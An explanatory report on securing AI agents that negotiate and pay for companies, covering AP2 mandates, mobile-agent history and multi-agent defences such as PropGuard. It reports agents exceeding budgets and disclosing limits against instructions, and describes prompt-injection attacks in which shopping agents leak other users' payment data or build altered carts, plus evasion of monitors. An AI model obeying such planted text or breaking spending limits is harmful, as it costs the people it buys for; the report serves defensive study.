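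The table covers 39 negotiations that ended in a deal with every pairing. DeepSeek-R1 is the stronger model.

| Buyer | Seller | Discount from retail price | Average price compared with equal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1.1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% lower |
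| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 6.9% lower |

A weak seller lost far more than a weak buyer. Zhu and colleagues describe the 14.1% as lost earnings, but it is a fall in the price. Because the seller's costs stay the same, its profit falls by a larger percentage. The average price was about $1.4 million, so houses dominate the last column.

Some agents broke explicit limits even without a dishonest counterpart. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases and, as a seller, accepted less than the wholesale cost in 7.9%. The stronger models broke these limits less often, but even DeepSeek-R1 exceeded its budget in 1.7% of cases.

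Project Deal tested newer models with real belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents traded for them without asking for approval. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

Anthropic also ran three parallel markets whose deals nobody carried out. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Across all four markets, Opus sold the same item for an average of $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, and the median price was $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

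The employees didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. A company therefore can't rely on staff complaints to discover that its agent bargains badly.

Anthropic was studying its own models, and the participants were colleagues with little reason to exploit each other. The experiment is still better evidence about unequal agents than a simulation with invented products, because the participants had set prices for things they owned.

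### What a revealed limit costs

Zhu and colleagues also saw buyers with generous budgets pay more than the retail price. In the conversations they examined, the seller asked about the budget early, the buyer disclosed it, and the seller raised its price to match. The buyers had instructions not to reveal their budget unless necessary.

Suppose the invoice company wants a scanner that the supplier lists at €5,000 and that costs the supplier €3,600. The buying agent may spend up to €5,600. It opens at €4,000, the sales agent asks for the list price, and they meet halfway:

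(€4,000 + €5,000) / 2 = €4,500

If the buying agent reveals its limit first, the sales agent can ask for €5,600, perhaps by adding a service package. Meeting halfway now gives

(€4,000 + €5,600) / 2 = €4,800

The disclosure has cost the company €300. If the buying agent instead accepts anything within its limit, it pays €5,600 and the loss is €1,100. The supplier's profit rises from €900 to €2,000, before the cost of any service it adds. Software that enforces the €5,600 limit would approve all three prices.

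A large budget may harm the buyer even if it stays secret. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, average discounts were almost 9 percentage points smaller at the largest budgets than at the smallest. They attribute this to agents that stop bargaining once a price is affordable. But part of the gap is automatic, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only buy at a discount.

The company can avoid both problems by keeping the limit out of the buying agent's context. The agent would receive a target price, say €4,400, and ordinary software would compare the final offer with the real limit. The software should check only one final offer per negotiation. Otherwise the sales agent could find the limit by raising its price until the software refuses.

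### How AP2 authorises a purchase

Once the agents agree, the supplier needs proof that the buying agent may spend the company's money. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this proof through mandates, signed records of what a user has authorised. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh et al., 2026) describes version 0.2, released in April 2026. This version has a checkout mandate for the merchant and a payment mandate for the companies that handle the money. Either mandate can be open, which sets conditions for a future purchase, or closed, which authorises one specific purchase.

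If the employee is absent during the purchase, it works as follows:

1. The buying agent drafts open mandates that may include a maximum amount and a list of permitted payees. A screen that no language model controls shows them to the employee for approval.
2. The employee leaves, and the agent negotiates with the supplier. The supplier signs the resulting checkout, which states the items and the price.
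3. The agent signs closed mandates with its own key. Both contain a hash of the supplier's signed checkout, a short value that changes if anyone alters the checkout.
4. The supplier verifies the checkout mandates. A credential provider verifies the payment mandates, including the conditions in the open one, and releases a payment credential for this purchase.
5. The supplier's payment processor settles the payment, and the parties receive receipts.

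If the employee is present, there are no open mandates, and the employee approves the closed ones directly.

The hash prevents the supplier from getting approval for one cart and charging for another. The signatures also prove that the employee authorised the agent to buy within the stated conditions, but they don't cover the conversation in which the agent chose the product and accepted the price. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an early test of AP2, describes the protocol as guaranteeing what it executes but not how the agent decides.

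AP2's designers expected agents to be misled and relied on the conditions in the mandates to limit the damage. The protocol's security document, which Louck and colleagues quote, calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible".

### Valid signatures on a manipulated choice

*Whispers of Wealth* showed that prompt injection could manipulate product rankings and expose user data in an AP2-style shopping agent. According to Louck and colleagues, that study tested a single shopping task in ten trials, with no harmless runs for comparison. Their tests are much larger and use the unmodified sample agents from AP2 version 0.2. In these tests, the attacker was a merchant who controlled the text and order of its product listings and the contents of the carts it signed. The merchant did not control the user's request, the user's wallet or the shopping agent's instructions.

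In the first attack, a listing contained instructions to look up another user's payment methods, and the shopping agent followed them in 90% of 50 trials. In the second, the listing's text caused the agent in 56% of 50 trials to build a cart that differed from the listing, for example in price or payee. These carts still had valid signatures. The researchers improved the wording over three rounds, and both figures come from the last. The first-round rates were 32% and 14%, so the final rates show what a persistent attacker might reach.

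The third attack contained no instruction. The merchant claimed, for instance, that the cheaper product was no longer available and that a dearer one had replaced it. Louck and colleagues counted how often the model then recommended the dearer product:

| Model | Recommended the dearer product |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.3% |
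| Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% |

Newer and larger models were not reliably safer. The rates for all seventeen Google models fell between 23.3% and 73.3%. Claude Opus 5 often checked availability with the merchant or suggested a third product, so a model can treat such a claim as unverified. Checking helps only if someone other than the merchant can confirm the answer.

Google's consumer assistant rejected the strongest sentence in all eight trials when a user pasted it into the chat. When the assistant found the same sentence on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all twelve trials. It never did so in the twelve trials where the page lacked the sentence. These samples are small, but they suggest that the assistant's protection covered user messages but not retrieved pages, where a merchant's text would normally appear.

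### Limits outside the model

Limits that ordinary software enforces work well against some of these attacks. Louck and colleagues applied the conditions available in AP2 to purchases that their attacks had already corrupted. A list of permitted payees blocked all 634 redirected payments, and a spending cap set at the requested price blocked all 534 inflated ones. The cap missed all 597 unrequested add-ons because they left the total unchanged. Comparing the cart with the products originally displayed would catch the add-ons.

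The mandate must contain these conditions. AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves the list of conditions empty, and the sample software treats an empty list as having no violations.

The cart does not show that a false claim influenced the choice. The structural checks proposed by Louck and colleagues accepted all 68 carts from successful attacks of this kind, because each contained a real product at its displayed price. The researchers therefore add a rule that asks the user to confirm when the chosen product costs more than the cheapest suitable one. This rule flagged all 68 carts, but also all 16 legitimate requests for a more expensive product in which the user had stated no budget. It did not flag the eight legitimate requests that included a budget.

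Louck and colleagues present a stated budget as the way to avoid asking the user needless questions without losing protection. But if the rule lets the agent buy anything within the budget without asking the user, a merchant can steer the agent to any product in that range.

A counterpart may also influence the spending limit itself. Aviv and colleagues demonstrated this on their own test system, since they found no complete public AP2 deployment. A user wanted a camera for at most $50. The merchant claimed in its catalogue that the purchase might need authorisation for up to $80, and its quotation tool returned a range of $50 to $80. A second agent should have objected, but a change to its instructions let it accept such explanations, and it did not warn the user. The user approved the mandate, and the merchant later charged $80 for the same camera, with all signatures valid.

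They recommend a fixed rule that lets merchants report prices but not raise a ceiling or remove a restriction. The approval screen should also show the exact maximum and state clearly whether the mandate allows payment to anyone.

Capping the scanner's price at the list price of €5,000 would limit the company's loss to €500, down from €1,100 under the original limit. A lower cap would save more but block some purchases the company wants. The company could instead collect quotations from other suppliers before the negotiation and have software send any price more than 5% above the lowest quotation to an employee. This check limits the harm from both hard bargaining and deception, and the company does not have to tell them apart.

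### Who bears the loss

If the buying agent overpays because of a false claim, the loss could fall on the company that authorised it, the supplier that made the claim, the developer of either agent, or a payment provider. Anthropic writes that policy and legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". That is a company's assessment, not a legal analysis, and general contract and fraud rules may still apply. It is unclear how a court or a payment network would apply them when neither side's employees read the conversation.

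AP2 keeps mandates and receipts as evidence for disputes, but this evidence may favour the supplier because it shows that the employee approved a limit, the agent stayed within it and the supplier delivered the agreed cart. Aviv and colleagues count the lack of records of individual decisions among the protocol's weaknesses, along with data-deletion rules that could destroy evidence. In a marketplace, the mandate may also name only the marketplace and not the seller.

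The invoice company can improve its position by keeping every message its buying agent received. It could also require the supplier to sign statements that affect the price, such as the claim that a cheaper scanner is no longer available. The supplier could not later deny having made a signed claim, though the claim might still be false.

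## Lessons from mobile-agent and FIPA research

The invoice company runs its buying agent on its own computers, but in the 1990s researchers designed agents that travelled to the supplier's computer and ran there. The supplier could then read or change whatever the agents carried.

*Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a mobile agent as a program that can stop on one computer, move to another and resume there. The agent carries its code and its state, including the data it has collected and its current position in the program. These agents contained no language model, so they followed steps a programmer had written in advance. A host is a computer that runs visiting agents, together with the software that executes them.

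Mobile agents had practical advantages on slow networks. An agent could search a large database on the machine that stored it, so nobody had to download the data. The owner of a handheld device could send out a shopping agent and go offline until it came back.

Jansen and Karygiannis sort the threats by attacker and target. The last column below adds a modern counterpart that is not in their guide.

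| Attack | Example from the guide | Counterpart in the invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| Agent on host | A visiting agent uses up the host's computing time | A malicious skill runs on the mail reader's computer |
| Host on agent | The host changes an agent's "sell" message to "buy" | A hosting company alters the case file on its servers |
| Agent on agent | An agent poses as a well-known vendor to get card numbers | The mail reader writes an approval in the policy checker's name |
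| Outsider on host | Someone intercepts a purchase order and sends it several times | Someone replays the approval for invoice 118 |

The guide also warns of endless conversations between agents and of attackers who fill an audit log so that the host shuts down its services. NIST withdrew the guide in 2018 because technology had become much more complex, but both warnings still apply to language-model agents.

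### What a host can always do

Most mobile-agent security research focused on protecting hosts from visiting agents. In the late 1990s, Wilhelm, Staamann and Buttyán complained in *On the Problem of Trust in Mobile Agent Systems* that researchers largely ignored the reverse problem of protecting agents from hosts.

Farmer, Guttman and Swarup (1996), in *Security for Mobile Agents*, explain why that problem is harder. A host can stop an agent halfway, run it incorrectly or send it to the wrong place. The owner usually can't check the result, because an owner who already knew the answer wouldn't have needed to send the agent. Test agents with known answers can miss a clever host that rarely cheats, and trials of registry agents have the same weakness. The host must also be able to read the agent's code to execute it, so the agent can't hide a signing key or card number from the host. Yee (1997),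 in *A Sanctuary for Mobile Agents*, likewise saw no hope of keeping such keys secret with standard methods.

Existing cryptography was enough for some other goals. An agent's author and sender could sign its code, and two hosts could encrypt the agent while it travelled between them. Farmer and colleagues thought safe programming languages and tests of an agent's state were also achievable, but only with new research.

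Farmer and colleagues give the example of an agent that compares flights from two competing airlines. The second airline could raise the fares the agent had stored from the first, or make the agent skip ahead to booking with the second. If the second airline is cheaper, the first could change the number of seats from two to 100. The agent would then reserve 100 seats with the second airline, which would turn real customers away. Farmer and colleagues conclude that an agent should make critical decisions on a neutral host, such as the customer's own computer, and that its owner should cryptographically seal any values that must not change.

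In another example, a security agent is meant to collect data from a suspicious computer and bring it home. The suspicious computer swaps the two addresses stored in the agent, which then collects data at home and delivers it to the attacker. The attack alters only the agent's data, so its code is unchanged and its author's signature is still valid.

### Five airlines and an altered price

*Mobile Agent Protection with Data Encapsulation and Execution Tracing* (Suen, 2003) describes a customer, Alice, whose agent visits five airlines to find a flight from Los Angeles to Chicago. It collects offers of $245, $259, $226, $300 and $240, in that order. If the agent stores these as plain numbers, airline 5 can change airline 3's $226 to $266, so that Alice buys from airline 5 and pays $14 more than necessary. The main protections of the period handle this attack differently.

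A *sandbox*, which restricts a program's access to files and the network, protects the airlines from Alice's agent but does not protect the agent from them. Sandboxes were also difficult to build. *Exploiting OS-level Mechanisms to Implement Mobile Code Security* (Felmetsger and Vigna, 2005) refers to a history of vulnerable or incomplete security mechanisms for mobile code.

*Signed code* lets each airline verify that the program comes from Alice and that nobody has changed it. The signature doesn't cover prices the agent collects later, so it remains valid after the attack. It also doesn't show that the code is safe, although Jansen and Karygiannis report that many users of Microsoft's Authenticode assumed signed code was safe.

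*State appraisal*, which Farmer and colleagues introduced in a companion paper, checks an agent's data each time the agent arrives at a host. The agent carries a signed test function, and the host grants privileges based on the result. A rule limiting Alice to two seats would catch the change to 100 seats, but the $266 fare would pass because it is plausible.

Vigna (1998), in *Cryptographic Traces for Mobile Agents*, proposed that each host log the agent's execution. As Suen describes it, the log lists every step and includes a signed value wherever the step used outside information, such as a price. The host sends a hash of the log and of the agent's resulting state to a trusted third party. If Alice becomes suspicious, she collects the logs and simulates the whole journey. Her simulation would still have $226 for airline 3 after the stop at airline 5, which would expose the change. But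 she has to suspect something first, and if she checks often, she might as well run the program herself. Hohl (1999), in *A Protocol to Detect Malicious Hosts Attacks by Using Reference States*, modified the method so that the next host does the checking. Neither version detects an airline that quotes a false price from the start, because the log will simply contain that price.

In *Protecting Mobile Agents Against Malicious Hosts*, Sander and Tschudin (1998) tried to keep part of the agent's program secret from the host that runs it. Suppose Alice compares flights by adding a secret penalty of $50 per stop to each fare. Her agent carries the 50 encrypted with her public key. Some encryption schemes let anyone combine two encrypted numbers into an encryption of their sum without being able to read either. An airline with a $226 flight and two stops encrypts 226 with the same key and adds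 the encrypted 50 twice. The result is an encryption of 326, which only Alice can read, and the airline never learns the penalty.

Sander and Tschudin showed how a host could run an agent's encrypted function if the function is a polynomial, and described how an agent could sign its results without revealing the key. This challenged the common belief that protecting such secrets required tamper-resistant hardware. However, the airline's computer can't read the agent's encrypted score, so the agent can't book a flight on the spot when the score is below 300. *Cryptographic security for mobile code* argues that for the host to learn any result, the parties need a third party they trust at least minimally. Encrypted functions also don't stop a host from deleting the agent or altering prices the agent stores unencrypted.

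### How chained signatures expose the change

Karjoth, Asokan and Gülcü (1998), in *Protecting the computation results of free-roaming agents*, address the altered price directly. In the version that Suen explains, airline *i* adds a sealed offer *Oᵢ* to the agent:

*Oᵢ* = Sigᵢ(Enc₀(*oᵢ*, *rᵢ*), *Hᵢ*), where *Hᵢ* = h(*Oᵢ₋₁*, *Pᵢ₊₁*)

The airline encrypts its price *oᵢ* and a random number *rᵢ* with Alice's public key. The random number prevents rivals from finding the price by encrypting likely fares and comparing the results. The airline then computes *Hᵢ*, a hash of the previous sealed offer and the identity of the next stop, *Pᵢ₊₁*, and signs the encrypted price and the hash together. Alice starts the chain with a dummy offer, *O₀*.

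Airline 5 can no longer read the $226, but it knows that airline 3 may be cheaper. When the agent returns, Alice verifies every signature and recomputes every hash.

| What airline 5 tries | What Alice finds |
|---|---|
| Replaces airline 3's offer with an encrypted $266 | The entry has no valid signature from airline 3 |
| Persuades airline 3 to sign a new offer of $266 | The hash in airline 4's entry matches only the old offer |
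| Deletes airline 3's entry | The hashes in the entries of airlines 2 and 4 no longer match |

A signature on each price alone would expose the first attempt, but exposing the other two requires the chain, because it ties each offer to its neighbours.

Suen describes an attack that still gets around this defense, in which a host cuts off the end of the chain and sends out its own agent to collect replacement offers. In a simple version, airline 5 keeps only *O₀* and *O₁*, sends them to airline 2 with its own agent, and names itself as the next stop. Airline 2 signs its $259 offer again, and airline 5 adds its $240 offer. Alice receives an intact chain with offers of $245, $259 and $240, and she never learns that her agent also visited airlines 3 and 4.

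If Alice had fixed all five stops in advance, she would notice that two were missing, but when the agent chooses its own route, she has no list to check against. Suen proposes another protocol, in which Alice signs an identifier for the journey and airlines can't update earlier offers. Roth (2002) warns that flaws in protocols can go unnoticed for a long time.

### FIPA's messages, directories and missing security standard

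Other researchers worked on agents that stayed in one place and exchanged messages, as most language-model agents do. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, developed a common message language for them. Each message has a type, such as a request or a call for proposals, and fields for the sender, the receiver, the content and the conversation it belongs to. A buying agent could send a call for proposals to supply a scanner, receive a proposal of €5,000 from a sales agent, and accept or reject it.

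FIPA defined its message types in terms of what agents believe and intend. An agent that sends an "inform" message is supposed to believe the content and want the receiver to believe it too. The receiver can't verify either condition, so a lying agent can send a well-formed message. Authentication doesn't solve this, as Jansen and Karygiannis point out.

A FIPA platform has two main services. The Agent Management System assigns each agent a unique name and can suspend or terminate it. Agents register the services they offer with the Directory Facilitator, and other agents search its entries. According to FIPA's specification, the directory cannot guarantee that these entries are accurate.

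In 1998, FIPA published a specification for agent security management, which gave each platform a security manager to enforce its policies. FIPA later marked the specification obsolete, and the set of standards it completed in 2002 contained no security specification. Two platforms could therefore comply with FIPA's standards and still have no common way to verify each other's signatures.

Platform developers had to add security themselves. JADE, a widely used Java platform that follows FIPA's standards, has a security add-on called JADE-S. It assigns every agent to an authenticated user, checks what that user's agents may do, and lets agents sign and encrypt messages. An early version also had delegation certificates, which let one agent pass permissions to another.

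The lack of a common standard mattered most between organisations that did not trust each other. Farmer and colleagues had already criticised a security design for KQML, an earlier agent language, because it assumed more trust than many applications would have.

### What carries over to language-model agents

These protections predate language-model agents, so applying them to such agents is an inference rather than a finding of the older papers. Four ideas seem to carry over well.

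Farmer and colleagues distinguish the author of an agent's program from the person who sends the agent. The invoice company needs to know who developed an outside agent, who operates it and for whom it acts, but A2A authenticates only the agent at the other end of the connection. Schmidt Sciences' *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (2025) calls for reliable attestation and identity tracking to support trust between agents. Signatures help only if the receiver verifies them. A LessWrong post about a swarm of language-model agents reports that they began signing messages on their own initiative, but only 429 of roughly 63,000 messages had a signature, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without verifying it.

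To limit delegation, Jansen and Karygiannis suggest sending out a "window shopping" agent that can compare prices but not spend money, and having a second agent on a trusted computer complete the purchase. Farmer and colleagues also expected a travelling agent to reserve a flight while the customer paid for it separately. The invoice company can similarly let its buying agent negotiate and leave payment to software that checks the purchase order.

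*Directories.* FIPA's disclaimer applies equally to present-day registries of agents, where an entry tells a client what an agent claims to do.

*Protection of accumulated results.* Ottenheimer and Schneier (2025), in *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*, argue that data must remain uncorrupted from input to decision. In the invoice system, each agent could sign its entry in the case file together with a hash of the previous entry. The mail reader then couldn't change the policy checker's verdict without anyone noticing, although it could still put a false account number in its own entry. The attack on Alice's chain suggests that the company should also store the latest hash where no agent can change it. Otherwise, a compromised agent could delete the most recent entries and continue from an earlier point.

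### Where the comparison breaks down

A sandbox can't stop an agent that has been tricked into misusing a permitted tool. If the payment agent accepts a false approval, it makes an ordinary transfer, which the sandbox allows. The sandbox can still limit side effects, as it did in the AgentWorm tests. Skills are closer to mobile agents because they can contain scripts, so code signing and sandboxing apply to them directly.

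Most language-model agents send text to each other instead of moving their code to another computer. This makes a hostile host less dangerous, though the company must still trust whoever runs its servers and models. Text has become more dangerous because, while Alice's program stored an airline's answer as data, a language model may follow it as an instruction.

The advice to make decisions on a neutral host is less useful when an agent can be misled by the text it reads. The buying agent runs on the invoice company's own server, but one supplier can still write that a competitor's price excludes delivery. If the agent believes this, the competitor's offer will seem more expensive, even though the supplier never had access to the agent's memory. Ordinary software could instead compare the total prices in the suppliers' signed offers, so neither supplier's text would affect the comparison.

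State appraisal has a similar limit. With both the security agent whose addresses were swapped and an agent misled by planted text, altered data changes what unmodified software does. A fixed rule can test whether a payment exceeds the purchase order, but no comparable rule tests whether a long conversation has misled an agent.

Execution traces would also prove less about an agent that uses a language model. Alice can rerun her program on the same inputs and expect the same result, but a language model may produce a different output each time. The log would have to record every model output as if it were an external input. An investigator could then confirm that the software had acted on those outputs, but not that the outputs were justified.

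## System-wide defences, recovery and testing

Signed log entries and spending caps each protect one part of the invoice system, but an attacker needs only one route around them. Yang and colleagues therefore describe attacks and defences by the routes they open or close.

### Attacks as paths

The scheme records where the attacker starts, which interfaces the attacker's influence crosses, and which security failure results. An attacker can start as an outsider who controls content or services the system uses, an authorised user, a member who controls one or more agents, or someone who controls infrastructure such as the coordinator or the software that stores the case file. A threat model also has to state what the attacker can alter and how long the access lasts, because the starting position alone doesn't determine what the attacker can do.

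An interface is a point where information, stored data, a decision or authority crosses from one part of the system to another.

| Interface | Example in the invoice system |
|---|---|
| Admission | An attachment arrives in the mailbox |
| Message transfer | The mail reader reports to the coordinator |
| State propagation | The mail reader writes to the case file, and another agent reads the entry later |
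| Authority transfer and action | The payment agent makes a transfer |
| Collective commitment | Five checkers vote on an invoice |
| Detection and intervention | A monitor blocks a message |

The path ends in one or more of seven failures: harmful influence that spreads beyond its entry point, loss of independence between agents, a corrupted group decision, a redirected goal, a leak, an action outside the authority originally granted, or a loss of service.

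In the invoice example, an outsider sends an attachment that makes the mail reader report a false approval and a new bank account. One attack path runs through admission, message transfer and action to a payment that nobody authorised. On another path, the false report travels through an entry in the case file instead of a message. The attacker and the loss are the same, but the two paths need different controls.

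Yang and colleagues found many studies of prompts that spread between agents and of manipulated group decisions, but few that show one agent redirecting another's goals over time. To show this, a study would have to state the protected goal and demonstrate that interaction between the agents caused an unauthorised departure from it.

### Five questions for a defence

Suppose the company installs a filter that reads every message from the mail reader to the coordinator and deletes any claim that somebody has approved a payment. Yang and colleagues would ask five things about it:

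| Question | Answer for the filter |
|---|---|
| Which path does it target? | False approvals that travel by message from the mail reader to the payment agent |
| What does it observe? | One channel, but not the case file |
| What can it change, and when? | It can edit a message before the coordinator reads it |
| What must it trust? | The software that carries the messages, and its own ability to recognise a claim of approval |
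| What can it repair? | Nothing that an agent has already stored or done |

When the poisoned invoice arrives, the filter deletes the false approval from the mail reader's report. But the mail reader has also written the approval into the case file, which the filter doesn't check. The coordinator finds the approval there and copies it into a payment order, and the company loses the money.

Three of the six routes listed earlier from the mailbox to the bank transfer begin with a message to the coordinator, and the other three begin with the case file. The filter covers at most the first three. Having the payment software check the account, outside any language model, covers all six. That check would not stop the mail reader from e-mailing the company's bank details to a stranger, because that path ends at a different tool.

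Applying the same questions to defences from earlier sections shows their limits. A warning about self-copying prompts works only if the agent that reads it follows it. Trust scores can reduce a hostile agent's influence on the next vote, but they don't remove a false entry the agent has already stored.

A monitor attached to one agent can inspect that agent's messages closely but may miss what happens elsewhere. A central monitor can detect more because it can follow a task's whole path through the system, but it may have only coarse logs. If it reads everything, it collects sensitive data such as bank details and spending limits in one place, and an attacker who controls it gains both that data and the monitor's power to intervene.

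### Finding suspect agents from message patterns

G-Safeguard, a defence from 2025, analyses the whole communication graph, in which each agent is a point and each message a link. Jing and colleagues describe it as a monitor for unusual patterns of propagation. It converts the messages into lists of numbers. A graph neural network, which combines information about each point with information about its neighbours, then estimates which agents are behaving abnormally. The system can then cut the links through which a suspect agent influences the others.

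The behaviour of neighbouring agents matters because a harmful message, such as a report that a supplier has changed banks, may look ordinary by itself. The pattern is more suspicious if the coordinator and the policy checker both switch from a well-documented bank account to a new one right after the mail reader mentions it.

This approach requires a reliable record of who sent what to whom, and training examples that resemble future attacks. Cutting links also interrupts legitimate work. For example, if the company disconnects the mail reader, it blocks every genuine invoice too.

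Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *PropGuard* that many graph detectors reduce several rounds of conversation to one fixed description of each agent. Such a detector may flag three agents as contaminated without identifying which one influenced the others. Their system, also called PropGuard, tries to recover the order in which the agents influenced one another and to repair the agents' work.

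### Tracing the spread and replaying the work

PropGuard draws a separate point for each agent in each round. The mail reader in round 1 and the mail reader in round 2 are therefore two points, with a link from the earlier to the later. Another link runs from a sender to a recipient that uses its message in the next round. The system then works as follows:

1. A small neural network reads only the agents' responses and gives each point a risk score.
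2. Starting from the points with the highest scores, an inspector agent examines nearby points in more detail, including the messages received, the contents of memory and the results of tools. It adds one point at a time to a suspicious region and decides when to stop.
3. A diagnosis step judges which points in the region are really harmful and whether the cause was a message, a tool result, a memory entry or the agent itself.
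4. The system treats harmful points with no harmful predecessor as the sources. It corrects them, for example by removing an instruction or cleaning a memory entry.
5. It reruns everything that depended on the sources, in the original order.

Yan and colleagues trained the inspector on simulated attacks in which they knew every contaminated point. For each region it selected, it received the reward

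*R* = *λ₁*F1 + *λ₂* Σ(*p*(*v*) − *γ*)

F1 measures agreement with the correct answer. If four points are contaminated and the inspector selects five, three of them correctly, its precision is 3/5, its recall is 3/4, and F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67. In the second term, *p*(*v*) is the risk score of each selected point *v*, and *γ* is a fixed penalty per point. A point with a score below *γ* therefore lowers this term, which discourages the inspector from selecting the whole system. The weights *λ₁* and *λ₂* set the balance between the terms.

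The table gives attack success rates for agents arranged in a chain. The first three attacks plant instructions while the agents answer different kinds of questions.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | PropGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, common-sense questions | 52.0% | 26.7% | 16.0% |
| Injection, general knowledge | 40.7% | 16.7% | 12.3% |
| Injection, mathematics | 24.7% | 23.0% | 8.0% |
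| Malicious tool results | 44.0% | 26.7% | 6.3% |
| Poisoned memory | 29.3% | 11.3% | 6.7% |

In a tree, PropGuard's rates ranged from 5.7 to 18.0%, compared with 14.0 to 27.3% for G-Safeguard. Other defences protected only some paths. AgentSafe, which restricts how agents share data, cut attacks through tools in the chain from 44.0% to 10.0% but made no difference to injections during common-sense questions. Challenger and Inspector, which are similar to the measures that worked well against faulty code in Huang and colleagues' experiments, raised attack success in mathematics from 24.7% to about 40%.

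PropGuard's developers made these comparisons and ran the rival systems themselves. The reported task scores rise in steps of about 1.7 percentage points, which would fit 60 tasks per setting, so the smallest differences may amount to one task. The large reductions are more convincing, but they were measured against the kinds of attack in the test, and an attacker who studies the detector could behave differently.

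PropGuard also needs an accurate history of messages, memory and tool results. Its threat model assumes that an attacker can contaminate agents' inputs but can't falsify the logs or control PropGuard itself. Its links follow agents and messages, so if the mail reader wrote a claim to the invoice system's case file, the claim would appear in the payment agent's memory with no link back to the mail reader. The company would have to record file reads and writes as links too. Otherwise, PropGuard might clean the payment agent's memory but leave the mail reader able to write the claim again.

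Replaying the work can correct a false summary, but it can't recover money already sent. If the replay uses the real payment tool, it may send a second transfer. The invoice company would have to disable transfers during the replay and compare the result with the bank's records before paying anything.

### Keeping the origin attached

Tracing is easier if each piece of information has its provenance attached from the start. For a supplier's account number, the record might show that it came from the attachment to invoice 118, that the mail reader extracted it, and that nobody has checked it against the company's records.

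Software can then restrict tool calls according to where their values came from. *ROPE* (2026) describes a defence for single agents that rejects a value in a tool call if it comes from content an attacker could have written. In one test, attackers spread a harmful goal over an inbox, a calendar and several files, so that no single item looked suspicious. None of these attacks succeeded against ROPE with any of the three models tested. With one model, 9.1% of the attacks succeeded against PFI, a rival defence. Agents using PFI completed 37 to 47% of the corresponding harmless tasks, compared with 61 to 87% without a defence.

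The harmful value has to come from somewhere, however many steps the attacker uses, so ROPE doesn't have to recognise the plan. But the software has to know the origin of the value at the moment of the call, and summaries make that difficult. Suppose the coordinator reads the mail reader's report, the purchase order and the supplier's record, then writes "Details updated, ready to pay." The software has three ways to label this sentence:

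- It can list all three sources. This is the cautious method described for confidential data, and it has the same drawback: a strict rule soon blocks almost every output.
- It can look for text copied from a source. This works for an account number but misses "details updated", which contains none of the original words.
- It can ask the coordinator's model to name its sources. The model may omit one, or planted text may persuade it to name the wrong one.

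Saving material to memory also changes its wording. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that models usually paraphrase what they save, so a search for the attacker's exact words may find nothing.

A more dependable design keeps important values out of the summary. Software copies the account number and its origin into separate fields that no model can edit. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) uses a related idea for shared memory. Each memory has a status that the language model can't see, and software checks this status and the memory's permitted scope before another agent may read it. This protects the status from a careless summary, although the software still has to assign the right status when an agent first stores the memory.

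### Why containment is not recovery

Stopping an attack from spreading doesn't remove what it has already left behind. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) describes an example from an experiment by Emergence AI, a New York company that develops agents. On 29 June 2026, the company started eight simulated towns from the same state, with ten agents in each. The agents could send messages, vote, run code and transfer the towns' own currency. In seven towns all ten agents ran on one model, and the eighth mixed several.

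Inc. Russia reports that most towns ran for 16 days and the mixed one for 21. The town whose agents ran on Grok 4.3 ended on the fourth day after all ten agents ran out of simulated energy, so only seven towns faced the attacks.

The first attack lasted from the fourth to the seventh day. Agents received a link to a malicious page from an unknown sender, then a similar message under another resident's name, and finally a message that itself contained the harmful instructions. In all seven towns, agents recognised the threat and warned others, but some kept interacting with the material, and in several cases agents saved it in long-term memory as useful technical information. About 46 hours after the attack ended, one agent tried to open the malicious link again.

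Techno-Science points out that a check immediately after the attack could have suggested that the problem was over. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance per hour of retrieving a poisoned entry. The chance that nothing happens during a 24-hour check is

0.98²⁴ ≈ 62%

Even after 46 hours it is 39%, so searching the memory for the entry is better than waiting to see whether an agent uses it.

The experiment doesn't show how common such delays are, because Emergence AI ran each town only once. The reopened link also doesn't establish a multi-agent effect, since a lone agent with long-term memory might have reopened it too. A second attack, on the tenth day, is more informative about groups. The researchers circulated a false memo about a law that would shut the towns down. In the town running on DeepSeek v4 Pro, several agents checked the claim and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes,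 but the false version continued to circulate. The correction was a new message and didn't change the copies that agents already had.

Ordinary memory management may not remove these copies either. *Zombie Agents* (2026) reports that shortening a memory, summarising it or ranking its entries by relevance did not reliably remove malicious instructions.

Restoring a backup can bring back false data or erase legitimate records. Suppose the poisoned invoice arrives on Monday and the company notices on Friday. Thursday's backup already contains the false account. Sunday's is clean but lacks four days of legitimate payment records, so the agents might pay those invoices again. Jing and colleagues also note that undoing a compromise becomes much harder once agents share memory.

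For Yang and colleagues, recovery means finding everything derived from the attack, withdrawing authority that it passed on, repairing the stored data and verifying that the protected property holds again. In the invoice system, this would involve four tasks:

1. *Find the descendants.* The company searches for every summary, approval and supplier record that depends on the false account. If the case file has no provenance, employees have to recheck everything since Monday.
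2. *Withdraw authority.* It cancels payment orders, credentials and scheduled jobs that agents created because of those entries.
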